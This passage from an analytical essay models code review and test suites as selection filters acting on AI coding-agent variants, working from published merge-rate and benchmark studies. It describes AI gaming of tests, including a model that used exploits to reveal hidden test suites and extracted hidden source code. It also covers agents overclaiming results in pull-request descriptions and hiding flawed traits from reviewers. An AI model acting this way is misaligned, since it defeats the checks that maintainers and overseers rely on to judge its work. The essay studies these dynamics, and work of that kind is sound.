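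The method also works for more than two variants. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* uses yearly counts to estimate a fitness value for each of several competing moves. A move's expected share next year is its current share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of all moves. The same calculation would work for five competing versions of an instruction file.

Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, explain that the assumed generation length only sets the units of s and the population size. Doubling it doubles the estimate of s and halves the estimate of N_e. The product N_e·s, which determines whether selection outweighs drift, therefore stays the same even if the assumed length is wrong.

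### A graded trait

Many traits vary by degree, such as how confidently an agent describes its own work. Let z be the trait, measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose an item passes with probability

P(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

In this logistic filter, a sets the overall pass rate and b sets the sharpness. Each extra standard deviation of the trait multiplies the odds of passing by e^b. A logistic regression of pass or fail on the trait estimates b.

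To turn b into a measure of selection, biologists calculate the selection gradient β, the average change in relative fitness per unit of the trait. The slope of the curve at any point is b × P(1 − P). Averaging this over all items and dividing by the overall retention rate r gives

β = b × mean[P(1 − P)] / r

If all items have roughly the same chance of passing, the mean is close to r(1 − r), and β is roughly b(1 − r). With assumed values of r = 0.7 and b = 0.5, this approximation gives 0.15, while the full formula gives about 0.14 for a normally distributed trait. The passing items then average about 0.14 standard deviations above all submitted items. Morrissey's *Analysis of univariate phenotypic selection* shows that this shift equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is the selection term of the Price equation. Only a fraction h of the shift reaches the next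 generation, where h is the parent-offspring slope.

The same shortcut gives s for a rare yes-or-no trait if b is small. It also shows that a filter that passes nearly everything selects weakly, even if retention depends fairly strongly on the trait. For example, at r = 0.95, a b of 0.5 gives a gradient of only about 0.025.

The shortcut always overstates selection, because the exact mean of P(1 − P) is r(1 − r) minus the variance of P. The error is large for a sharp filter. Iowa State University's *Logistic Regression Analysis of Selection and Estimation of Selection Gradients* applies the full formula to a classic dataset of 87 male sparrows, 51 of which survived. The regression coefficient for body length was −2.43 per standard deviation. The full formula gives a gradient of −0.50, while the shortcut would give −1.01, which is twice as large.

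### Several filters in a row

Most variants face more than one filter. If each survivor of the first goes on to the second, the retention rates multiply, and so do the relative advantages:

1 + s = (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)(1 + s₃)…

Suppose automated tests keep 95% of changes to files with the skipped-test line and 90% of the others, and reviewers then keep 76% and 80% of the changes that passed. The line has a 5.6% advantage in testing and a 5% disadvantage in review. Overall, 72.2% of changes to files with the line get through, compared with 72.0% of the others, so s is only 0.003. A company that logged only the test results would overestimate s about twentyfold.

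Each filter's pass rate must be measured on the items that reached that filter. Multiplying pass rates that were each measured on all items gives the wrong overall rate if the tests remove the changes that reviewers would have rejected. For a graded trait, the shifts in the average at successive filters sum to the total shift, provided that each shift is measured between the items entering a filter and those leaving it. *Phenotypic selection* (Morrissey, 2020) likewise treats lifetime selection as a series of episodes, and raises the problem of missing one.

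### What a retention rate rules out

A retention rate limits how strong selection can be before anyone has measured a single trait. If a filter keeps a fraction r of items, each survivor has relative fitness 1/r and each discarded item has 0. The average is 1, so the variance is r × (1/r)² − 1, which simplifies to

I = (1 − r) / r

Biologists call this variance the opportunity for selection. The idea goes back to a 1958 article by the geneticist James Crow, reprinted as Crow (1989), *Some Possibilities for Measuring Selection Intensities in Man*. *Cancer incidence increasing globally* gives Crow's index for deaths before adulthood as the proportion dying divided by the proportion surviving, which is the same formula.

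At r = 0.7, the opportunity for selection is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so one round of filtering can shift the average of any trait by at most √0.43, or 0.65 standard deviations. If carriers of a rare trait always pass while other items pass at a rate of 0.7, s reaches its maximum of 1/0.7 − 1, again 0.43. Even with that advantage, the trait would take about 20 generations to spread from one file in a thousand to half of all files.

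The limit on s also sets a minimum fidelity. A rare trait persists only if f(1 + s) > 1, and since 1 + s cannot exceed 1/r, f must be greater than r. Das and colleagues measured a fidelity of 0.58 for stated goals. With r = 0.7, a rare trait with that fidelity would become 17% less common each generation even if all its carriers passed. It could still persist if agents kept reinventing it or if its carriers left more copies after passing.

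Differences in copying after the filter can matter much more than the filter itself. If survivors leave different numbers of copies, the opportunity for selection rises from (1 − r)/r to (1 − r)/r + I_c/r, where I_c is the variance of those numbers divided by the square of their mean. In a library where most teams copy a few popular files, I_c might be 4. With r = 0.7, the opportunity for selection would then be 6.1 instead of 0.43.

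These limits are usually far above the actual selection. According to *Opportunity for natural selection among some selected population groups of Northeast India*, Crow's index would equal the real effect only if every difference in survival were selective and fitness were completely heritable. Reviewers reject changes for many reasons unrelated to anything a later copy could inherit, such as duplicated work and bad timing.

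Comparing whole lineages gives a tighter estimate. *Measuring maternal line selection driven by differential survival in ex situ collections*, a study of plants kept for conservation, calculates the variance in relative survival between groups of seeds with different mothers. A company could do the same with files that descend from different templates. If the templates' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 70%, the opportunity for selection between templates is (0.05/0.7)², or about 0.005, a small fraction of 0.43. If each rate comes from only 100 decisions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so most of this variance would be noise.

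### How many decisions it takes

With n decisions on each variant, and retention rates close to r, the standard error of the estimated s is approximately

√[(1 − r)/r × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Detecting s = 0.01 at two standard errors requires a standard error of 0.005. At r = 0.7, this takes about 34,000 decisions on each of two equally common variants. If A is rare, the estimate for B is already precise, so about 17,000 decisions on A are enough. But if A occurs once in a thousand submissions, getting 17,000 decisions on A requires logging about 17 million decisions in total.

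| s to detect at r = 0.7 | Decisions on each of two equally common variants | Decisions on a rare variant | All decisions, if it occurs once in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 340 | 170 | 170,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,400 | 690 | 690,000 |
| 0.01 | 34,000 | 17,000 | 17 million |
| 0.001 | 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 1.7 billion |

These figures are all calculated from an assumed retention rate. They are somewhat optimistic, because a study will miss s about half the time when its true value is two standard errors from zero. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice the data, or about 67,000 decisions on each variant for s = 0.01.

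The formula also assumes independent decisions, but one reviewer may make hundreds of them. If each reviewer sees only one variant and makes 50 decisions, with a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same reviewer, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or about 3.5. Giving every reviewer a mix of both variants removes much of this problem, because a strict reviewer then lowers both retention rates.

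Selection can be too weak to detect but still strong enough to matter. If N_e is 1,000 and s is 0.01, N_e·s is 10, so selection clearly outweighs drift. But a study with 1,000 decisions per variant has a standard error of 0.03 and would usually miss an effect that small. Finding no significant difference in such a study therefore doesn't show that chance determines which variants survive.

### Telling selection from drift

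A variant that becomes more common may have an advantage or may have spread by chance. Two measurements of its frequency can't show which if the population size is unknown, because either strong selection or strong drift could explain a large change. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) presents a test for series of three or more measurements.

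Their frequency increment test uses the fact that drift has no preferred direction. Let ν_i be the variant's share at time t_i. The test rescales each change by the amount of scatter that drift would cause:

Y_i = (ν_i − ν_(i−1)) / √[2ν_(i−1)(1 − ν_(i−1))(t_i − t_(i−1))]

Under drift, these increments are approximately normally distributed around zero, with a variance that depends on the unknown population size N_e. An ordinary t-test can still check whether the average increment differs from zero, because it estimates the variance from the increments themselves. For L increments with sample standard deviation S, the test statistic is the average divided by S/√L, which is compared with a t-distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom.

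Suppose the skipped-test line appears in 10, 14, 13, 19, 24 and 28 of 100 files over six successive generations. The five rescaled increments are 0.094, −0.020, 0.126, 0.090 and 0.066. Their average is 0.071 with a standard error of 0.025, which gives t = 2.87. The p-value is 0.045, so drift alone would produce a trend at least this strong, in either direction, in about one case in twenty.

In simulations with a population of 10,000, Feder and colleagues found that the test had substantial power once N·s exceeded 10, but lost power when selection was very strong, because a strongly favoured variant takes over so quickly that later measurements contain no information. For a variant that starts at 50%, they estimate that 100 generations are best for detecting an s of around 0.03, and 1,000 generations for an s of around 0.003. Small samples also reduce the test's power. In one virus experiment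 with at most ten individuals per sample, it detected selection on only one mutation, although most of the mutations were probably beneficial.

Many short time series can replace one long one. Feder and colleagues pooled repeated yeast competitions, each with only two time points, and treated each repeat as one increment. They detected selection in every population from the two largest size groups but in only about 34% of those from the smallest. A company with many separate departments could use the same method by measuring a variant's share in each department twice, as long as the departments don't copy from one another.

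Linguists have already applied the test to language change, a process without genes. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016, a preprint of a 2017 *Nature* article) examined 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using about 700,000 occurrences from two centuries of American texts. At the usual 5% threshold, the study could reject drift for only six verbs, and in four of those cases selection favoured the irregular form. It also showed that averaging the data over longer periods can make pure drift look like a smooth S-shaped takeover, so a rising curve on a company dashboard is weak evidence of selection.

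Averaging data over periods, or binning, also affects the test itself. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 ways of binning the same texts. With most of them, the test still found selection in three to seven verbs, so the general conclusion held, but the verbs often differed. "Sneak" showed significant selection with almost all the methods that put equal numbers of words in each bin, but with none that used equal numbers of years.

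The 100-file example has the same problem. If a company averages the six counts in pairs, the shares become 12%, 16% and 26%, and the p-value rises from 0.045 to 0.23, although the files and their history are the same.

Karjus and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true s. Without selection, the test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as it should, but binning raised this rate. Binning also made the test miss strong selection. When they compressed 200 generations into ten bins, it missed more than 90% of cases with s = 0.1, because so few points covered the change. They recommend trying several binnings, reporting any differences, and having at least about 100 observations per bin.

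Guerrero Montero and colleagues use a newer method that estimates s and N together by finding the values that make the observed series most likely. They simulate 1,000 series without selection to see how often a drift-only model fits as badly as it fits the observed series. Their approximation allows for variants that disappear or take over, whereas the frequency increment test assumes normally distributed increments. When they applied both methods to the verbs, 28% of the increment test's results failed a check of that assumption. However, the newer method's results still varied with the binning, which they attribute to the data rather than the method.

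Software companies have an advantage over linguists because they can use a complete version history to count every file in every generation. But the frequency increment test works poorly when a variant's frequency is near 0% or 100%, and a dangerous variant may never exceed 1%. Comparing retention rates directly is more promising for such variants, though it can require millions of decisions.

### Sources of bias

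More data make an estimate more precise but do not remove bias. A company can remove some biases with a randomised comparison, assigning each incoming task to variant A or B by chance and running both over the same period.

Confounding by task and project is probably the most common problem. Suppose filters keep 90% of the work on easy projects and 50% on hard ones, whichever variant produced it. If 80% of A's work is on easy projects but only 40% of B's is, their retention rates are 82% and 66%. The formula gives s = 0.24 even though the variants perform identically on every project. Time series can be confounded in the same way. Karjus, in *Selection above the baseline*, notes that words can become more common because people discuss their topic more, and a line about database migrations would spread during a year of migrations for the same reason.

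A line can also spread because of other text in the same file. Teams may copy a file for its good build instructions and get the skipped-test line with it. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish selection on a gene from selection on another gene completely linked to it. Random assignment of tasks removes confounding by project, but isolating the line's effect also requires two files that differ only in that line.

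Leaving out discarded variants can reverse the sign of s. Suppose A and B each produce 100 drafts. A deletes 40 and submits 60, of which reviewers accept 54. B submits all 100, and reviewers accept 60. In the review log, the retention rates are 90% and 60%, so s appears to be 0.5. As shares of all drafts produced, the rates are 54% and 60%, so s is −0.1. *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* describes the same problem in animals, where selection has already removed an "invisible fraction" of the population before sampling. Randomisation solves this only if the company counts every task from the moment of assignment, including those that never reach review.

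A variant's advantage may also depend on how common it is. Reviewers might overlook a shortcut in one file but ban it once they see it in thirty. The opposite happens when teams prefer whatever most other teams use. *Dominant words rise to the top by positive frequency-dependent selection* (2019) reports this second effect for competing words with the same meaning. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) cites a simulation in which variants grew because they had been growing, without any selection, and still produced the familiar S-shaped curve.

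Even with randomisation, a comparison at a share of 50% estimates s only at that share. Testing several shares shows whether s is frequency-dependent. *Negative frequency-dependent selection is intensified at higher population densities in protist populations* compared strains of a single-celled organism at starting shares of 10%, 50% and 90%. At high population density, s depended on the starting share, while at medium density the effect was not significant. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, estimate frequency dependence in cultural traits. For a new variant in a deployment pipeline, the advantage at very low shares matters most because it determines whether the variant can spread.

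Filters also change, for example when a company replaces its review model or adds tests. If s is 0.1 for ten generations and −0.1 for the next ten, a variant that starts at 50% rises to 72% and then falls to 47%. An estimate over the whole period would show almost no selection. Karjus and colleagues give a similar example, in which the frequency increment test detects only drift.

Guerrero Montero and colleagues extended their method to estimate when s changed, and tried it on five sets of Spanish words affected by spelling reforms. The method detected a change within twelve years of the official date in every set. In two of them, however, the old spelling was already disappearing quickly before the reform, so the date alone did not show that the reform caused the decline. A company that logs every change to its review rules can estimate s separately for each period. If it runs both variants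 at the same time, a rule change affects both and won't look like an advantage for the newer one, but the estimate may no longer hold after the next change.

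## Code review and test suites as filters

Automated tests usually check an agent's code before a human reviewer does. Plenty of public data cover both filters, but they are observational because nobody assigned tasks to agents at random. Most also compare whole products, such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, rather than small variants of one agent. Each value of s here measures an advantage in passing a filter. Merged code is not offspring, so this advantage leads to extra copies only if people copy what passes.

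### How test errors change s

A test suite can pass code that doesn't work (a false pass) or reject code that does (a false failure). Suppose a variant writes working code for a fraction q of its tasks, and the suite rejects a fraction α of working code and passes a fraction β of broken code. The variant's retention rate is then

r = q(1 − α) + (1 − q)β

If two variants have q = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the better one has an s of 0.2 under perfect tests. If the tests reject a random fifth of all working code, the retention rates fall to 0.48 and 0.40, but s is still 0.2 because both rates shrink by the same factor. If the tests instead pass a fifth of all broken code, the rates are 0.68 and 0.60, and s falls to 0.13, so false passes weaken selection for working code.

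False failures matter more once a variant games the tests by getting code past them without doing the task properly. If such a variant passes every time, its s against the honest variant with q = 0.6 is 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.67. If the tests also reject a fifth of the honest variant's working code because their author didn't foresee those solutions, s rises to 1/0.48 − 1, or 1.08.

Tests that reject correct solutions seem to be common in benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from open-source projects, and hidden tests decide whether an agent's proposed change resolves each one. In a 2026 audit of 138 of these problems, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500. OpenAI also found about 30% of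 the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, to be broken.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a much lower figure for false failures. METR had project maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. METR also counted actual wrong rejections, whereas OpenAI counted problems whose tests could cause them.

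Benchmark tests are only a proxy for a company's own tests. An agent in a live project can usually read the tests and often edit them, which makes them easier to game. But a company can repair a test that keeps rejecting good code.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

METR's main comparison was about false passes, which are patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches that five models had written for 95 issues. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so their decisions were noisy. After adjusting for this noise, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about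 half of the patches that passed the tests.

Without the adjustment, the models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, and the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 37% of those that passed. They rejected some patches for poor style, but others were false passes in the strict sense because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, so a working team would probably merge more.

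### The advantage of gaming tests

These pass rates limit what a variant could gain by gaming the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest of the five models, passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, passed on 63. A variant of the older model that got all its failing patches past the tests would have an s of 2.2, while a variant of the newer model that did the same would have an s of 0.51. On a fixed set of tasks, the possible gain from gaming shrinks as models improve. Developers tend to give better models harder tasks, though, which restores some of that gain.

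Review can remove most of this advantage. Let t be the share of tasks on which honest work passes the tests, m the share of those patches that reviewers accept, and g the share of gamed patches that they accept. If the variant games only the tasks it would otherwise fail, then

s = (1 − t)g / (tm)

METR's data give t = 0.56 and m = 0.37. If reviewers accept 5% of gamed patches (g = 0.05), s is about 0.1. If they accept gamed patches as readily as any other passing patch, s is 0.79. METR did not measure g, so its data don't narrow this range. s can also be negative. It is −0.1 if reviewers catch every gamed patch and the variant games a tenth of the tasks it could have solved honestly.

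Live projects give a rough idea of how much a test failure lowers the chance that code is merged. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in public GitHub projects, of which 71.48% were merged. Each additional failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. At that merge rate, a variant with one fewer failed check would have an s of about 0.04, and one with three fewer about 0.12. Code that fails checks is often worse in other ways too, so a variant that hid a failure without fixing the code would probably gain less.

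METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on whether a filter recognises cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task it packaged exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

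| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. They are also not pass rates, so they can only bound s. On tasks of 11.3 hours, the model succeeds half the time if cheating counts as failure, and at most 100% of the time if it counts as success. On these tasks, a cheating variant therefore has an s of at most 1 against a variant that fails whenever the first one cheats. A real honest variant would solve some of the tasks the first one cheats on, which lowers the limit.

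METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording influence how often a model cheats. If so, part of the difference in cheating rates between two variants comes from their prompts and task wording, and their copies would not inherit that part.

### Merge rates depend on the sample

Most studies of how reviewers treat agents' code draw on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. Ehsani and colleagues studied its subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks that indicate popularity). Projects merged 82.59% of Codex's pull requests and 43.04% of Copilot's. The formula for two variants and one filter would give Codex an s of 0.92, which is very large by the standards of population genetics.

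Other selections from the same dataset give a much smaller difference. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) began with 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, of which 6,774 (61%) were merged. It then removed pull requests without any human comment, leaving 9,799. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept 7,156 closed pull requests in projects with permissive licences that someone other than the pull request's creator had reviewed or commented on. It also included a comparison limited to the 11 weeks when all five agents were active.

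| Selection | Codex | Copilot | Devin | s of Codex over Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including open ones (Ehsani and colleagues) | 83% | 43% | 54% | 0.92 |
| Closed, with a human comment (Peralta and colleagues) | 71% | 59% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Closed, with outside review or comment (Pinna and colleagues) | 78% | 68% | 62% | 0.15 |
| The same, common 11 weeks only | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0.18 |

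Pinna and colleagues selected 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's, because few of Codex's drew outside attention. One reason is that Codex opens pull requests from the account of the developer who started it, while Copilot uses a bot account.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Developers merged their own agent's work in 81% of Codex's merged cases, while someone else had to merge Copilot's. Of 306 fixes that developers merged themselves, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those had no human text attached. Developers may also discard bad results before opening a pull request, so Codex's merge rate could exclude many of its failures.

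Task type affects merging but explains little of the gap. Pinna and colleagues report acceptance rates ranging from 84% for routine chores to 55% for performance work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives each agent's merge rate and number of pull requests for every type of task. Based on those figures, Copilot would still have a merge rate of about 43% if it had Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own success rate on each type.

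Two agents' acceptance rates can differ simply because they were measured over different periods. In the data selected by Pinna and colleagues, Copilot's acceptance rate over the whole period was 10% higher than Devin's in relative terms, but in the 11 weeks with data for both, each had a rate of 68.0%. Devin's rate had risen from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, and its longer average included the weak early months. The cause of that rise is unknown, but it could be model updates, users learning what to ask for, or a change in the work they gave it.

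### How much belongs to the project

Qi and colleagues found that the project's earlier treatment of agents had the strongest influence on merging. They started with 71,677 pull requests from a later version of AIDev, narrowed them with a text filter and two language models, and checked each remaining case themselves. By the end of the data, people or automatic rules had closed 1,105 of the 1,262 fixes, and 57% of the closed fixes had been merged.

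Projects accepted 33% of the fixes if they had merged at most 40% of the agent pull requests they had previously decided, 84% if they had merged more than 90%, and 57% if they fell in between. If one of two identical agents worked in the lowest group and the other in the highest, a naive comparison would give the second an s of 1.5.

Codex's advantage over Copilot shrinks once project history is equal. Across all closed performance fixes, Codex's merge rate is 73% and Copilot's is 50%, which gives an s of 0.44. Qi and colleagues list both agents' rates in five bands of projects, grouped by how often each project merged its other agent pull requests. Weighting the bands equally for both agents changes the rates to 62% for Codex and 56% for Copilot, and s drops to 0.10. Copilot had the higher merge rate in two of the five bands.

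Differences between projects therefore account for about three quarters of the apparent selection in this example. The adjustment may go too far, because a project's merge rate on other agent pull requests can include other pull requests from Codex. If Codex writes better code, projects that use it will have higher merge rates, and the adjustment will wrongly attribute some of Codex's advantage to the projects.

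*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compares pull requests from agents and people in 280 repositories that received both. Differences between repositories accounted for 27% of the variation in the underlying tendency to reject agents' pull requests, and 13% for people's. In a larger sample of agent pull requests, they accounted for 26% even after Russo adjusted for which agent wrote each one.

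These shares imply that a repository one standard deviation stricter than average multiplies the odds of rejection by about three for agents and about two for people. If an average repository accepts 70% of agents' work, one that is one standard deviation stricter accepts 44%, and one that is one standard deviation more lenient accepts 88%. Two identical agents, one in each of these last two repositories, would differ by an s of 1.0, slightly more than the difference between Codex and Copilot in the data of Ehsani and colleagues.

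Some of this variation may arise before anyone reviews the code. Russo ran the same comparison on pull request size, which the author sets before review begins, and found that it also depended more on the repository for agents than for people. Projects may differ in the tasks they give agents as well as in how strictly they judge the results.

A company that wants to estimate s should therefore compare variants within the same repository. Comparisons across repositories need far more decisions than calculated earlier, because decisions from the same repository resemble one another. Many pull requests from one strict project provide little information about the agent.

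### Why projects reject pull requests

Selection on behaviour also requires that rejections depend at least partly on behaviour. Ehsani and colleagues randomly sampled 600 rejected pull requests, with all five agents represented, and could still access 562 of them. Two researchers assigned each a main reason for rejection.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Abandoned, with no meaningful human interaction | 228 |
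| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| No functional content | 13 |
| Agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Wrong task description, wrong branch or licence problems | 13 |

Abandonment and duplication make up two thirds of these rejections and reveal little about how the agent behaved. An agent may open more duplicates than another because its user started it several times on the same task, or because it tends to repeat existing work. Only the second cause reflects a trait of the agent, and the two can't be told apart from the counts.

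Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests with at least one human comment each. In 35.7%, they found a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer reporting that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the rejected performance fixes. In 37 cases, Devin had closed its own pull request under a rule that closes pull requests after seven days of inactivity.

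These shares lower the upper limit on s. In the selection with human comments, the retention rate r is 0.63, so the usual limit, 1/r − 1, is 0.59. If a rare variant avoided every clear failure by the agent but was otherwise as likely to be rejected as before, its retention rate would rise by 0.37 × 0.357, or 0.13, and its s would be 0.21. If it also avoided every unexplained rejection, the limit would be 0.40. A variant that hid its failures instead of avoiding them would have the same limits, but it would reach them only if it deceived the reviewer every time.

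### Which traits reviewers respond to

The best-measured trait that affects merging is a harmless one, the share of a fix's changed lines that are deletions rather than additions. Qi and colleagues found that this share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones, and the difference held within Copilot, Codex and Devin separately. Merged fixes also had a larger share of deletions in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. Fixes that replace old code seem more likely to be merged than fixes that mostly add new code.

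With the agent, the description and the project's history held constant, ten percentage points more deletion multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.3. At the overall merge rate of 57%, this corresponds to an s of about 0.10. The effect was clear in projects that had merged a moderate share of agents' earlier work, but Qi and colleagues detected none in projects that rarely merged it, where a trait has little chance of changing the reviewer's decision.

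Other visible traits made no detectable difference. Once Qi and colleagues compared fixes by the same agent, the length of the description, the number of bullet points and the use of exaggerated wording didn't differ between merged and rejected fixes. Changes to the tests appeared in 35% of merged fixes and 37% of rejected ones. This gives an s of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.05, so the data rule out a large advantage but not a modest one.

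Rahman and colleagues found a similar disconnect for commit messages, the short notes that explain a change. Averaged over task types, a language classifier rated 32% of Codex's messages as good, the lowest share of the five agents, yet Codex had the highest merge rate. This suggests that good ones aren't essential for merging, but a comparison of five agents that work in different projects can't show that reviewers ignore the messages.

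Exaggeration is closer to the behaviour described in the claim about scheming. Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, by the same agent in the same repository, without showing it the outcomes. The model labelled the descriptions of 14 rejected fixes and 7 merged ones as overclaiming. If these labels are right, overclaiming was a disadvantage in review. This is weak evidence against selection for deceptive descriptions, because there were only 21 cases and a language model applied the labels.

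Yet false claims do get through. Qi and colleagues rebuilt and ran 30 merged performance fixes, and 9 of them brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Another 3 brought smaller gains than claimed. One Codex fix, which a developer merged after four minutes, was supposed to store the data for an audio display so that zooming would not recompute it. The code checked a storage field that it never filled, so it still recomputed the data each time.

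Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected fixes that came with a measurement, and only 6 of these claims held up. Of the merged fixes, 18 met the standard for a real improvement. The two groups differed in how the researchers chose the fixes, how often they ran them and what counted as success, so comparing them doesn't show whether reviewers select for real speed. The experiment therefore doesn't give a filter sharpness b for real performance.

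### When reviewers read less

Code review can select for a trait only in code that someone reads. Russo reports that only 39.7% of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's selection drew a review or comment from an account other than their author's. More than half of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. In the repositories that Russo used to compare agents with people, 9.6% of agents' pull requests and 2.9% of people's were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment.

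The absence of a comment doesn't prove the absence of review, since a developer can read a change and merge it without writing anything. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests, and they note this limit. Even among merged pull requests with at least one human comment, Peralta and colleagues saw no feedback followed by a revision in 79.1% of the cases they inspected. In another 7.7%, reviewers added their own commits before merging, so the merged code was partly human work.

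Reviewers who comment mostly stay within the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The real share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern across project sizes. Still, review should be less able to select against a trait whose consequences appear elsewhere in the codebase, such as rewriting a function that already exists.

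Evidence about workload is less direct. Farrag cites one earlier study that links reviewers' workload to the quality of their reviews, and another that found a smaller share of useful comments on changes that touch more files. Farrag also cites discussions in which developers describe low-quality AI contributions as moving work from the contributor to the reviewer. None of this measures how s changes as the queue of agents' pull requests grows.

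Review probably selects less strongly for a trait when reviewers read fewer changes, as a calculation with assumed numbers illustrates. Suppose reviewers read 40% of changes and accept 60% of those, while 80% of unread changes get through. A trait that raises acceptance from 60% to 66% for changes that are read has an s of 0.10 in review, but only 0.033 overall. If reviewers read only 20% of changes, the overall s falls to 0.016.

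Selection against a harmful trait weakens in the same way. If reviewers reject the trait whenever they read the change, its s is −0.33 when they read 40% of changes and −0.16 when they read 20%, so a busy team lets more harmful code through. But the advantage of a variant that hides the trait from reviewers over one that shows it openly also falls, from 0.50 to 0.19. Overloaded review makes concealment less necessary, so it should do more to preserve sloppiness than to favour sophisticated deception.

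### After the merge

Merging is only the first decision to keep code. Someone may later revert the change, rewrite it or delete the feature. Each of these acts as another filter, and a variant's relative advantages at each filter multiply. For example, a gaming variant might have a 10% advantage up to the merge, but if 80% of its code survives the next six months, compared with 90% of an honest variant's, the combined factor is 1.10 × 0.80/0.90, or about 0.98, which is a disadvantage of about 2%.

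The closest available evidence is about the quality of merged code, not how long it lasts. Of the 30 merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues ran, 14 changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover. They also cite a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that being merged is a poor indicator of a fix's later code quality. Pinna and colleagues cite a longer study of projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, where the gain in development speed faded after about two months but code complexity and automated warnings kept accumulating.

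Such problems could either shorten the life of merged code or make it harder to remove. A company can use its version history to find out which, by tracking each agent's merged lines and counting how many remain after, say, 30, 90 and 180 days. It should compare lines of the same age from the same repository, because projects rewrite some parts much more often than others. It should also check why lines disappeared, since lines deleted along with a whole product aren't evidence about the agent that wrote them.

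### Estimates for the two filters

The retention rates below come from counts in the studies, except the rate for tests followed by maintainer review, which combines METR's pass counts with its average gap. The ceilings (1/r − 1) and the values of s are calculations.

| Filter and trait | Retention rate r | Ceiling on s | Best estimate of trait-related s | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests: gaming every task otherwise failed (METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.66 | 0.51 | Between 0 and 0.51 | Low, because the success rate of gaming is unknown |
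| Benchmark tests, then maintainers: same trait (METR, five models) | 0.21 | 3.8 | About 0.1 if maintainers accept 5% of gamed patches | Very low, because the 5% is assumed |
| Live projects: one failed check fewer (Ehsani and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.04 | Low, because better code also fails fewer checks |
| Review with human comments: no clear agent failures (Peralta and colleagues) | 0.63 | 0.59 | At most 0.21, or 0.40 with unexplained rejections | Moderate, as a limit only |
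| Performance fixes: Codex over Copilot, equal project history (Qi and colleagues) | 0.50 for Copilot | 0.98 | 0.10 | Low, because the adjustment may remove real differences |
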